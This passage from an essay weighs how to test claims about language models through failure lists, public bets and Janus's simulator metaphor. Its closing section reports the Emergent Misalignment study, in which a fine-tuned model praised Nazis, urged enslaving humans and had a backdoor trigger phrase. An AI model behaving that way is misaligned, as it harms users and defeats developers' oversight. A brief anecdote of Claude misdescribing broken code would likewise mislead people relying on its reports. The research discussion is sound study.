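At the same temperature, the number of successes rose from two to eight, a much larger improvement than five percentage points. The 2020 model at temperature 0 did better than both. On these prompts, temperature made more difference than two years of development. But twenty prompts are a small sample, and the runs also differed in other ways. The 2022 answers were often longer, which left more room for a mistake, and one failed only because it suggested that a diner without a spoon might ask for a fork.

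The overall rise from 45 to 50 per cent is too small to interpret. Even if the tests had been a random sample of a larger set, the figures would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18.

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a user of the LessWrong forum asked it for answers of no more than 50 words, gave it the 15 prompts Alexander had picked for his post, and judged all 15 answers correct. Those prompts did not include most of the August 2020 list.

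No one seems to have published a rerun of all 80 prompts on a 2026 model. Such a model would very probably get the prompts about the frogs, the cookies and the dining table right, because GPT-4 already managed similar ones and later models are far more capable. On prompts with no definite answer, like the one about soup and eyeglasses, the mark would depend on the grader. A current assistant might also treat the prompt as a request for advice instead of continuing the story, and the grader would then be marking a different task. Even a perfect score would not show why the model succeeded.

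### Where a pass can come from

The prompts have been on the web since 2020, along with some of the right answers. Next to the failed continuation about the dining table, Marcus and Davis explained that people can tip the table on its side or take off its legs. A model trained on that page might repeat the advice without being able to solve a similar problem. The presence of test items in training data is called *contamination*. Marcus raised this possibility in June 2022 in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* and noted that companies keep their training data secret. The companies could also have added examples aimed at a failure that a critic had made famous.

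New prompts of the same difficulty can test this explanation. In 2022, Alexander checked each GPT-2 prompt with a similar one and concluded that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples by hand, though he did not print all the variants. A LessWrong reader who tried a couple of variants on GPT-4 found that it did just as well on them. These checks make pure memorisation unlikely for the prompts involved, but they were too few to rule out a smaller effect.

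Post-training may also explain why a model passes a test that an earlier one failed. Alexander credited the improvement to size, but by 2022 OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so his results do not show what a larger base model would have done. A 2026 assistant may also pass by using a search engine or a calculator, unless the tester turns these off.

The wording of the prompt can also determine the result. One of the GPT-2 prompts has a speaker leave some keys in a pub, go home and say, "My keys are now". The newer GPT-3's completion put them in the speaker's purse. Alexander thought this was a fair reading of "now", which suggests that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, the model's answer was that they were on the table in the bar.

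Gwern concluded from cases like this that sampling a model's answers can prove that it has some knowledge, but not that the knowledge is missing. A failure may come from a poor prompt or setting, and another attempt might succeed. By this principle, the purse is weak evidence that GPT-3 could not keep track of the keys, and the answer to the direct question is better evidence that it could.

The principle has a limit, because a tester who keeps trying will sometimes get the right answer by luck. One AI Dungeon player asked how many cookies were on four plates that held two each. The player needed 20 tries to get the answer eight, and most of the other answers were four. A program that picked numbers from one to ten at random would have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of picking eight at least once in 20 tries. A success is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the number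 of attempts.

Without such a limit, people could use the principle to defend a claim of ability against every failure, since an untried prompt might still work. Michael's reading of Bender and Koller has the reverse problem, because however many tests a model passes, it might still fail another. The principle also does not address reliability. Marcus had called GPT-2's knowledge "superficial and unreliable", and a model that gives the right answer once in 20 tries is unreliable even if it has the relevant knowledge.

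### Examples or forecasts

Alexander saw the lists as part of a cycle. A company releases a model, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander did not think this refuted Marcus. He pointed out that someone could fix one silly mistake in the old chatbot ELIZA without giving it any real intelligence. But he complained that none of Marcus's examples had shown what the models lack, since each was "corrected within a year or two". That overstates his own results, because some answers in his retests were still wrong.

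Marcus replied that the particular prompts had never been the point. He and Davis had borrowed access for about 150 tests, which he said was enough for "a pretty good hunch". Their article in MIT Technology Review had sorted the problems into six kinds: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. Marcus accepted that any given prompt was now more likely to get a right answer, but he saw no sign that any model had solved any of the six. He gave a new example, in which Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, with the explanation that a new cow must be born.

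Offering examples as illustrations is reasonable, but it makes the claim much harder to refute. If a model fails one prompt in 50, a determined tester will find failures of all six kinds, and a patient enough tester will still find them at one in 5,000. The time the search takes is more informative. Marcus expected GPT-4 to make fewer "absolute howlers per attempt", so he accepted that the rate might fall while the failures continued. If he and Davis had logged the number of attempts per failure for each model since 2020, a grader could now see how quickly the rate fell.

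The February 2025 LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* makes a different accusation, stated in its title. If the accusation is true, Marcus made a factual mistake, and a grader could confirm it by running the tasks on a model available when he wrote.

Most failure lists also lack a human comparison. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. He asked whether the child had a model of the world. One child is very little evidence, and she may have made mistakes for different reasons than GPT-3 did. Still, if people who have an ability often fail a test of it, a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

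The same post led to a dispute over the word "prove". In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus quoted Alexander as attributing to him the claim that GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus objected that he had called them evidence and would never have claimed proof. Alexander told his readers about the complaint in *Open Thread 228*, and his post now says "provide evidence" where Marcus quoted "prove". The current version no longer shows the wording Marcus objected to, so a grader should look for early copies of what both sides wrote.

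Alexander's more serious objection was that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that GPT models would never solve. Scott Aaronson similarly asked for tasks that a future GPT-10 would still do poorly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus replied that he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh.

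Marcus's commitment is unusually clear about which systems it covers, but it has no deadline, and its condition may never be met. Companies have since added post-training and tools, so nobody is likely to build a model that differs from GPT-3 only in size. A 2026 system could therefore do everything Marcus listed without obliging him to make the video.

### The argument in 2025

Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, announced that he had won a bet with a reader about image generators. Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the win but denied that it showed mastery of *compositionality*, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Marcus had asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, and it failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person meant to have one arm had two, and the bear meant to have three heads had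 two. He also repeated his warning about contamination, since the prompts in the bet had been public for years.

In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander answered that GPT-4o easily handled other prompts of about the same difficulty. If so, contamination does not explain Alexander's result. The failures Marcus reported can be just as real, because his prompt asked for five figures with something odd about each, which is more than the wager's prompts required.

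In the comments under Alexander's post, a reader asked Marcus whether he had been wrong about how far larger models would get. Marcus asked which claim the reader meant, and said his main claim, from 2022, still seemed true: pure scaling of training data would not solve reasoning or hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The reader went back to the 2020 essay, which had called GPT-2's reasoning "far from adequate". In one of the essay's examples, everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives in Springfield. A current model correctly concluded that Peter loves Susan. Marcus replied that he had dealt with this in 2022, and that well-known examples are a poor test of broad abilities because companies can train on them.

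Marcus's texts from 2022 largely support his account of what he had claimed. In June of that year he gave a less than 20 per cent chance that scaling and the existing kinds of network alone would produce general intelligence and reliable reasoning. The sentence about inadequate reasoning described GPT-2 accurately, so a later model's success cannot make it false.

The reader's example does bear on Marcus's explanation, which blamed GPT-2's poor reasoning on the lack of a reliable representation of meaning. If a later language model reasons well, either it has acquired such a representation or it can manage without one, and Marcus did not say which in his reply about public examples. His 2025 wording, "pure scaling of training data", is also narrower than his 2022 estimate. It leaves out post-training, whereas the estimate arguably covered any system built only from the usual networks, however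 it was trained. A grader who uses the 2025 wording will therefore excuse some successes that would count against Marcus under the 2022 wording.

The exchange also covered a challenge Marcus had set in 2014, which was to build a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. Marcus wrote that of course nobody had solved it. Readers answered that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini model about a video. Neither side could show that the other was wrong, because Marcus had never specified which videos and questions to use or how many answers had to be right.

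### What a list needs before it can test a metaphor

Marcus and Davis did not design their lists to test "autocomplete" or "parrot", and the lists could not have done so. A list that could test these metaphors has fixed items, and its author publishes their exact wording, the settings, the number of attempts and the marking rule before the test. The author also keeps every prompt, including those that an earlier model passed, so that readers can calculate a failure rate for the whole set.

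The list has to name the class of systems it covers, such as base models of any size or assistants without tools, and set a deadline. Marcus set one in July 2025, when he predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He did not define "easy", but he had just reported finding half a dozen clear failures in under an hour, which others could use as the standard.

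By the deadline, the public items will be in models' training data, so the author also needs held-out variants. A third party could write 200 more prompts of the same kinds and keep them private until the test. It would help if the third party also gave them to some adults and children, to find out how often people fail them.

Finally, the author has to explain why the metaphor implies failure on these items. Marcus and Davis did so in their Technology Review article, where they compared GPT-3 to somebody cutting and pasting text and said that it wrote "You are now dead" because such phrases often follow stories like the one about the juice. By itself, this explanation doesn't show why GPT-3 should fail, because it accounts equally well for an answer they marked as a success. When the story had bleach instead of grape juice, GPT-3 put the drinker in hospital.

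The explanation does imply that changing the liquid from one prompt to the other should make little difference to the ending. In 2020, at temperature 0, it made little difference. Bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant all led to hospital, and grape juice led to death. In 2022, the newer model's continuation had the drinker taste the bleach and spit it out, while the drink with grape juice would "probably be fine".

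A user of the cut-and-paste metaphor could write 100 such pairs and predict that a named class of models will give both stories the same kind of ending in at least 80 of them. Another user might expect the models to tell the liquids apart, because the training text contains many warnings about bleach. If both wrote down their numbers before the test, the result would count against at least one of them.

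## Public bets

Two people who bet have to agree beforehand on a test, a deadline and someone to judge the result. Just after making a bet with Scott Alexander, a reader of his blog known only as Vitor called bets a tool for stating intuitions in a form that can turn out false, and said they make it harder to change the criteria later.

### Five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things a prompt named but often combined them wrongly. When the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick ended up on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear within a few months. Vitor, who bet $100 against him, replied that systems like DALL-E could not handle meanings that require "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence.

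The test had five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its beak
- an oil painting of a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, they would give the prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, and make ten pictures from each. He would win if at least three prompts each produced a picture that was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

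Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen did not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his professional labellers to judge the pictures, and they accepted only the one of the cat. They thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

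In 2025, Alexander wrote that "we agreed" robots could stand in for people. Vitor replied that they had never agreed to this, and that Alexander had declared victory without asking. In his 2022 post, Alexander called the robot a "not-in-the-original-bet demand" and did not mention Vitor's consent, which supports Vitor's account. Alexander may have misremembered.

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
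|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Chen's labellers | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen and his team | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's approval | 5 |

The result depended a good deal on the judge. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90 per cent chance that Chen would declare the bet won in 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022), but Chen did not. To forecast this well, they had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how much the models would improve. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four passes for Imagen 3 from only four pictures per prompt, while Alexander counted three.

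Little was left to dispute by the deadline. According to Alexander, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. If a model gets each picture right with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which is about one half when *q* is 1/15. A model with an even chance on each prompt has an even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, so a model that got 14 pictures in 15 wrong could still have won the bet about half the time. But it would have drawn all five scenes correctly on the first try only once in about 760,000 attempts. Vitor had realised soon after making the bet that counting the best of ten pictures made it too easy, but kept to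 it.

### What Vitor lost

Vitor admitted to having been too pessimistic about the models, "but not by a lot", and pointed out that a two-year deadline would have reversed the result. The gradings are consistent with the point about the deadline, since DALL-E 3 had passed only two prompts by January 2024. Vitor still thought composition was one of the main things current AI struggled with, and gave an example from programming. When told to add a small feature to a script, Claude described its changes neatly but returned a file that did not run and was about half as long as the original.

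The original argument assumed that composing scenes requires a world model and that systems like DALL-E lack one. Someone who accepts GPT-4o's success can give up the first assumption, say that GPT-4o has acquired a world model, or say that it is not a system like DALL-E. The third reply has some basis, because DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, while GPT-4o produces pictures with the same network that handles text.

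Still, the result should lower confidence in Vitor's view. Anyone who believed the problem was as hard as general intelligence should have thought it unlikely that a system without general intelligence would solve five examples by 2025. Vitor can answer that nobody has "truly" solved it, and Alexander reported that GPT-4o failed on a more crowded prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key. But neither of them had defined "truly solving", so no number of correct pictures could have refuted that part of the view.

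Alexander introduced Vitor's comment as an example of readers calling AI a pattern-matching "stochastic parrot", and he took the bet's result as support for his view that understanding is just matching deeper patterns. But Vitor's comment does not contain the phrase, and Vitor says they do not support stochastic parrot theories. A grader should therefore not count this bet as a loss for the parrot metaphor.

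Alexander's looser forecasts did worse than his bet. He first expected the wait to be a few months, but it was almost three years. In the post explaining the bet, he also extrapolated from the past that a DALL-E 3 would appear within a year or two, be much bigger but "otherwise basically no different", and solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 appeared on time but passed only two of the five prompts. This guess deserves only a small penalty because he had called it "dumb pattern-completion", but it was a forecast about how the problem would be solved, which the bet did not test.

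Marcus had stayed out of the bet because a company can fix any specific known problem with extra training data. In *Image generation*, published in June 2025, he reported that Google's newer Imagen 4 had failed all four times he asked for horses riding astronauts. The failures show that some leading image generators still lacked this ability, but they don't contradict the bet's result, because the terms let Alexander choose the best model.

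### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made a more ambitious bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

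| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

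To win, Brundage needs AI to manage at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, because there are only seven other tasks. Each of these three counts only if AI does it with little or no human involvement.

Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from Marcus's earlier proposals but left out physical ones, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. They did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Leaving these out makes the bet a fairer test of Brundage's views about software, but it also removes the tasks most relevant to critics like Bender and Koller, who argue that a system trained only on text has no connection to the physical world.

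Marcus and Brundage later amended the mathematics task in their bet. It had asked for the translation of "arbitrary" proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about this with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. The new version covers only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or reachable from them with a limited amount of extra reading. They left the number of extra pages to be announced. The system must translate proofs from 20 papers in different areas and get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 95 per cent of papers would pass only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Marcus and Brundage both published the change well before the deadline, so neither can fairly accuse the other of rewriting the terms to suit the result.

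The judges, whom both bettors must approve, have broad discretion. They may consult anyone and take months to decide. They can count a task nobody has attempted as feasible if it would have taken about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. They also decide how general a system must be. The bettors ruled out ten entirely separate systems but allowed some tailoring to each task.

As of June 2026, the announcement still names no judges and records no result, and the deadline is more than a year away. People already disagree about individual tasks. Marcus had forecast that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* reports that in September 2025, traders on the prediction market site Manifold gave a 28 per cent chance that one would. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged that Marcus had been right, though AI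 could "perhaps" do the reading task.

The wording of the programming task will matter. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March 2026, describes AI agents doing jobs that would take people weeks or months. They wrote a web browser and a C compiler, though "not perfectly". If the judges take "bug-free" literally, these programs do not count, but hardly any large program written by people would count either.

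Judging the creative tasks depends more on taste. A related forecast was that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure or visual novel as good as some admired examples. The August 2026 post *Hurtling through 2026* finds that this forecast was clearly not met, though the task is only loosely comparable to writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. As for discoveries, AI was contributing to research mathematics by 2026, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges may have to decide whether a major theorem qualifies.

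### What the stakes imply

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. If *p* is his probability that AI will manage eight tasks, he breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20/22, or about 91 per cent. If seven tasks were certain and the three prize-level ones were independent and equally likely, each of those three would need a 55 per cent chance for the probability of at least one success to reach 91 per cent.

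We can infer much less about Marcus's beliefs from the same stakes, because he would expect to gain if he put Brundage's chance of winning below 91 per cent. He could accept the bet whether he thought Brundage would probably win or was certain Brundage would lose. Marcus and Brundage added a note to explain that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

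Even for Brundage, 91 per cent is a lower limit only if the bet is about money. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. Suppose Brundage gives himself an 80 per cent chance. In money alone, he would lose $2,400 on average (0.8 × $2,000 − 0.2 × $20,000 = −$2,400). But if he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 90 per cent as much good as a dollar given to his own, each dollar won or lost counts for only 10 cents, and the expected loss is equivalent to $240. He might happily accept that to draw attention to his forecast.

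Beliefs also change after people have fixed the stakes. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that the market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt breaks even if the probability of a crash is one in six. In a later comment, he put the probability at about one in eight and accepted that he should now expect to lose, but kept to the bet. A grader who calculated his current belief from the stakes would get it wrong.

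Anyone who wants to score a bettor should also ask them for a dated probability. Other people's forecasts can't replace the bettor's own. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed 54 forecasters giving Brundage a 17 per cent chance of winning, which is evidence about the bet but not about what Brundage believed.

### The bet Alexander declined

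In June 2022 Marcus also offered Alexander a bet about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Marcus was willing to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 but more data. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what such failures showed. Marcus thought they showed that the models lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander thought people, too, build their reasoning out of pattern-matching, and that larger networks might do the same. A bet can settle a disagreement only if the disagreement leads the two sides to expect different results, and both views implied that Marcus and Davis would find failures in GPT-4. If Marcus's view gave this a 98 per cent chance and Alexander's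 gave it 95 per cent, finding the failures would produce a Bayes factor of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which only slightly favours Marcus's view.

Alexander instead published forecasts with probabilities, and three of them concerned how people would build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alexander gave 90 per cent to its being a descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave 66 per cent to its also lacking any major addition of the *neurosymbolic* kind that Marcus favoured, in which engineers combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. And he gave 40 per cent to its needing no further paradigm shift at all. Since each forecast includes the one before, they divide the possibilities as follows:

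| How the first AGI is built | Probability |
|---|---|
| Deep learning with no further paradigm shift | 40% |
| Deep learning with some other paradigm shift, but not a neurosymbolic one | 26% |
| Deep learning with a neurosymbolic shift | 24% |
| Something not descended from deep learning | 10% |

Marcus could have given his own figures for the same four rows. A bet on them would have tested the real disagreement much more directly than a bet on GPT-4's mistakes, but it would have been hard to settle, because these forecasts have no deadline and Alexander did not define a paradigm shift. Some people would count a language model that writes and runs its own code as neurosymbolic, and others would call it a language model with a tool.

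### Testing a date or testing a metaphor

Most public bets about AI avoid this difficulty by asking only whether some system will do something by a certain date. Alexander (2022) reported in *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* that Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AGI would exist before 2029. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes another, in which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. One milestone was for any "model/ensemble of models" to score above 80 per cent on every part of MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects.

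That wording makes the bet easier to judge, but the result won't show whether the winning system resembles autocomplete, a parrot or a simulator. In a later comment on the Manifold page, one of the bettors said he expected to lose, explaining that his timelines had been too long and that he had not extrapolated past trends carefully. He could correct those mistakes about how fast AI would progress without changing his mind about how the models work.

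The bet between Marcus and Brundage has the same limitation. Suppose that in 2027 a company adds a large symbolic reasoning system to a language model and the combination does nine of the ten tasks. Marcus would lose, though the result would support his view that language models need such additions. He would win if a plain language model did seven tasks and failed to write a good enough screenplay, even though it would have done much more than many people expect from autocomplete.

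Some of Marcus's other forecasts do name a design. One, listed in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, is that pure large language models will still hallucinate in 2029. This is closer to a test of a metaphor, but "pure" is a problem here, as it was in Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic, because by 2029 there may be no leading product that everyone accepts as pure.

Even after losing a bet with a clear deadline, a bettor can still try to defend the view behind it. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* worried that one of them might admit losing by the letter of the bet but still count the prediction as correct "in spirit". This would be harder to do if each side also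 wrote down what its view implies.

### A bet between autocomplete and simulator

A bet can separate two metaphors only if their users expect different results. Suppose one user takes "autocomplete" to mean that a model mostly continues the last few lines of text in the most common way, and another takes "simulator" to mean that the model continues a text according to who is in it, even if they were described much earlier.

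They could test this with a short story that opens by explaining that Tom, a pupil, never carries when he adds. Several hundred words about lunch and the weather follow. Then the teacher asks Tom for 47 + 38, and the text stops just before his answer. The right answer is 85, but someone who does not carry would add 7 and 8, write down the 5, add 4 and 3, and get 75. A second version is identical except that the opening describes Tom as careful and accurate. The first user expects 85 in both versions, while the second user expects 75 in the first version and 85 in the second.

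The terms might read:

- **Model:** The first base model with at least 30 billion parameters whose developer publishes its weights after 1 January 2027. It runs without tools. If no such model appears by 30 June 2027, the bet is off.
- **Test:** After the release, a third party writes 200 pairs of stories, using random two-digit sums that require carrying. The model completes each story once at temperature 0, and only the first number it writes counts.
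- **Check:** If the model gives the right sum in fewer than 180 of the stories about the careful Tom, the bet is off, because a model that cannot add reliably would make the other results hard to interpret.
- **Result:** The simulator user wins if the model gives the answer without carrying in at least 120 of the 200 stories about the careless Tom. Otherwise the autocomplete user wins.
- **Stakes:** Each side puts up $100 and publishes a probability.

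Suppose the simulator user gives this result an 80 per cent chance and the autocomplete user gives it 20 per cent. If the test goes ahead, each expects to gain $60. A win for the simulator user would favour that user's reading by a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a loss would favour the autocomplete user's reading by the same factor. Neither can try the stories on the model first, because the model does not exist when they sign.

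The bet covers only base models. Post-training might teach an assistant to correct Tom's arithmetic, and either user could then blame the post-training for losing the bet. Predictions about an agent would need a separate bet.

Some people who call language models autocomplete would refuse to take the first user's side. They would say a good autocomplete uses the whole story, including the opening, and so should write 75 for the careless Tom. On this test, their reading of the metaphor gives the same forecast as the simulator metaphor, so they would need to find another result on which the two differ.

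## Expectations recorded before an experiment

The story about Tom's sums would give users of the simulator metaphor a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. So far they have mostly argued from experiments that other people ran for other reasons. The most ambitious of these arguments, published on LessWrong in 2026, is that the metaphor had implied one of the most surprising findings in recent AI safety research. This makes it a good case for checking a claim of foresight against dated texts.

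### What Janus committed to in 2022

Safety researchers had long sorted imagined AIs into types, such as agents that pursue goals and oracles that answer questions. As Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators*, Janus argued that models like GPT are instead simulators, and called the characters and objects in their text *simulacra*. A student's failed exam is evidence about the student, not about the laws of physics, and a wrong answer from GPT may likewise be evidence about the character it was writing rather than about the model.

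Some of Janus's statements rule out specific behaviour. An agent that cared about predicting text would try to make its text easier to predict, and would resist being switched off. Janus wrote that such behaviour "would be very unexpected in GPT", because during training the model is never exposed to the consequences of text it has written. Testing this prediction requires care, because base models often start repeating one sentence, which is very easy to predict. An experimenter would have to distinguish a preference for easy text from a side effect of choosing probable tokens.

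Janus also expected fixed tests to keep underestimating GPT-3, since each prompt tests only one of the many characters that might attempt a task. This resembles Gwern's principle about sampling and has the same weakness if nobody limits the number of prompts. A third claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any aims and any level of skill up to its own. No single failure can refute this claim, although one example can support it.

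Two qualifications affect how the theory can be scored. Janus applied it to GPT only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that the network has learned the prediction task and not some other goal that happened to fit the training data. A user can therefore blame a contrary result on a failure of inner alignment. Janus also left open how post-training would change a simulator's behaviour, so anyone who uses the 2022 post to predict what further training does to an assistant has to add their own assumption about this.

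### Whether the metaphor describes the inside of a model

In 2024, *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* said that nobody seemed to have disagreed with Janus in nearly two years. A commenter pointed to two people who had. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thought Janus had noticed something that earlier speculation missed, but did not find it useful to think of language models as "simulating stuff". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Janus's core thesis wrong.

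Habryka took a simulator to be something that predicts a process by stepping it forward in time, and doubted that GPT works this way. One of his examples was a web page that prints a hash followed by the text that produced it. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into the text. The person who made the page started with the text, but the model receives the hash first, so retracing the person's steps would not help it predict what comes next. Habryka also expected a model given hard arithmetic or geography to mostly solve the problem, with little modelling of whoever wrote it.

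Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models probably do not run a simulation forward internally, and that Janus might have picked a better word, but he said the post had described a kind of AI that the older types left out. Another commenter compared the two readings. In the one this commenter thought correct, the simulated world is the text itself, and GPT is the rule that adds the next token to it. In the one they thought mistaken, GPT contains a model of the Earth and works out what will happen there.

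Habryka then asked what the first reading rules out, since AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other games, also moves from one state to the next. The commenter answered that a user cannot get AlphaZero to imitate a particular player, such as Magnus Carlsen, by showing it the start of one of his games. Another reviewer turned this into a rule for base models, which is to work out which real process most probably produced the text so far and then predict what that process would write next. The reviewer called the rule a good first approximation but said it fails when a text gives a very large number and says its factors will follow, because the real process knew the factors and GPT will not.

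In a later review, Janus called the post mostly obvious and uncontroversial. Janus wrote that people who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it, though some had "correctly hallucinated" things Janus believed. This makes grading harder, because a reader's inference may match the writer's opinion without being in the text.

The first reading fits the 2022 post better. It is consistent with the hash example, but Habryka pointed out that much of it only restates the task on which engineers trained the model. He also reported that readers had used the post to predict that models could never outperform people. That failed prediction counts against those readers, because Janus had argued that a predictor's abilities can exceed those of the people it learned from.

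### Insecure code and praise for Nazis

The finding that the 2026 post claims for the metaphor comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They took GPT-4o, which had already been post-trained, and trained it further on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant wrote some with a security hole it didn't mention. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming.

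When a user complained of boredom, the model suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. When asked who it would invite to a dinner party, it named leading Nazis and praised their propaganda. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people in ways its developers had tried to prevent. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the team had preregistered, the rate was about 6 per cent, and this figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was. Several open models showed the effect too, mostly more weakly.

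The controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, so training on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal if the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained that phrase. Training on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, produced a similar effect, at least when the questions had the same format as the training data.

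Before publishing, the team asked other researchers how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, so respondents could not judge with hindsight. Respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise for Nazis and the hostility to humans.

Expectations recorded beforehand are much better evidence than anyone's memory, but these can't settle what the simulator metaphor implied. The word "surprising" doesn't specify a probability, and a general group of researchers includes people who use the metaphor, people who reject it and people who have never thought about it. To score the metaphor, the team would have needed to ask respondents which account of language models they favoured and compare answers from a reasonable number of people in each group.

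### The case for a successful prediction

The 2026 LessWrong post starts from the idea that a language model treats its training examples as evidence about who is writing. An assistant that keeps adding security holes, and never makes any other kind of mistake, is unlikely to be incompetent. It could be a spy, a lecturer's assistant preparing examples for a course, or an internet troll who enjoys sabotage. The examples fit all three, so training makes all three more probable. At an imaginary dinner party, a spy would behave well to protect their cover, and the lecturer's assistant would have no reason to misbehave, but a troll would be offensive about everything. The trained model is therefore usually polite but sometimes vile.

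This account explains the controls well. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful assistant is still the best explanation of the examples, so nothing about its character needs to change. The post's writer credits the metaphor with predicting the kind of misbehaviour, its breadth, its rough frequency, its appearance in base models, and the results with sinister numbers and with requested code, but concedes that the last two or three might not count as surprising. The writer thinks the experiment moderately supports the theory and gives stronger evidence that the theory is useful.

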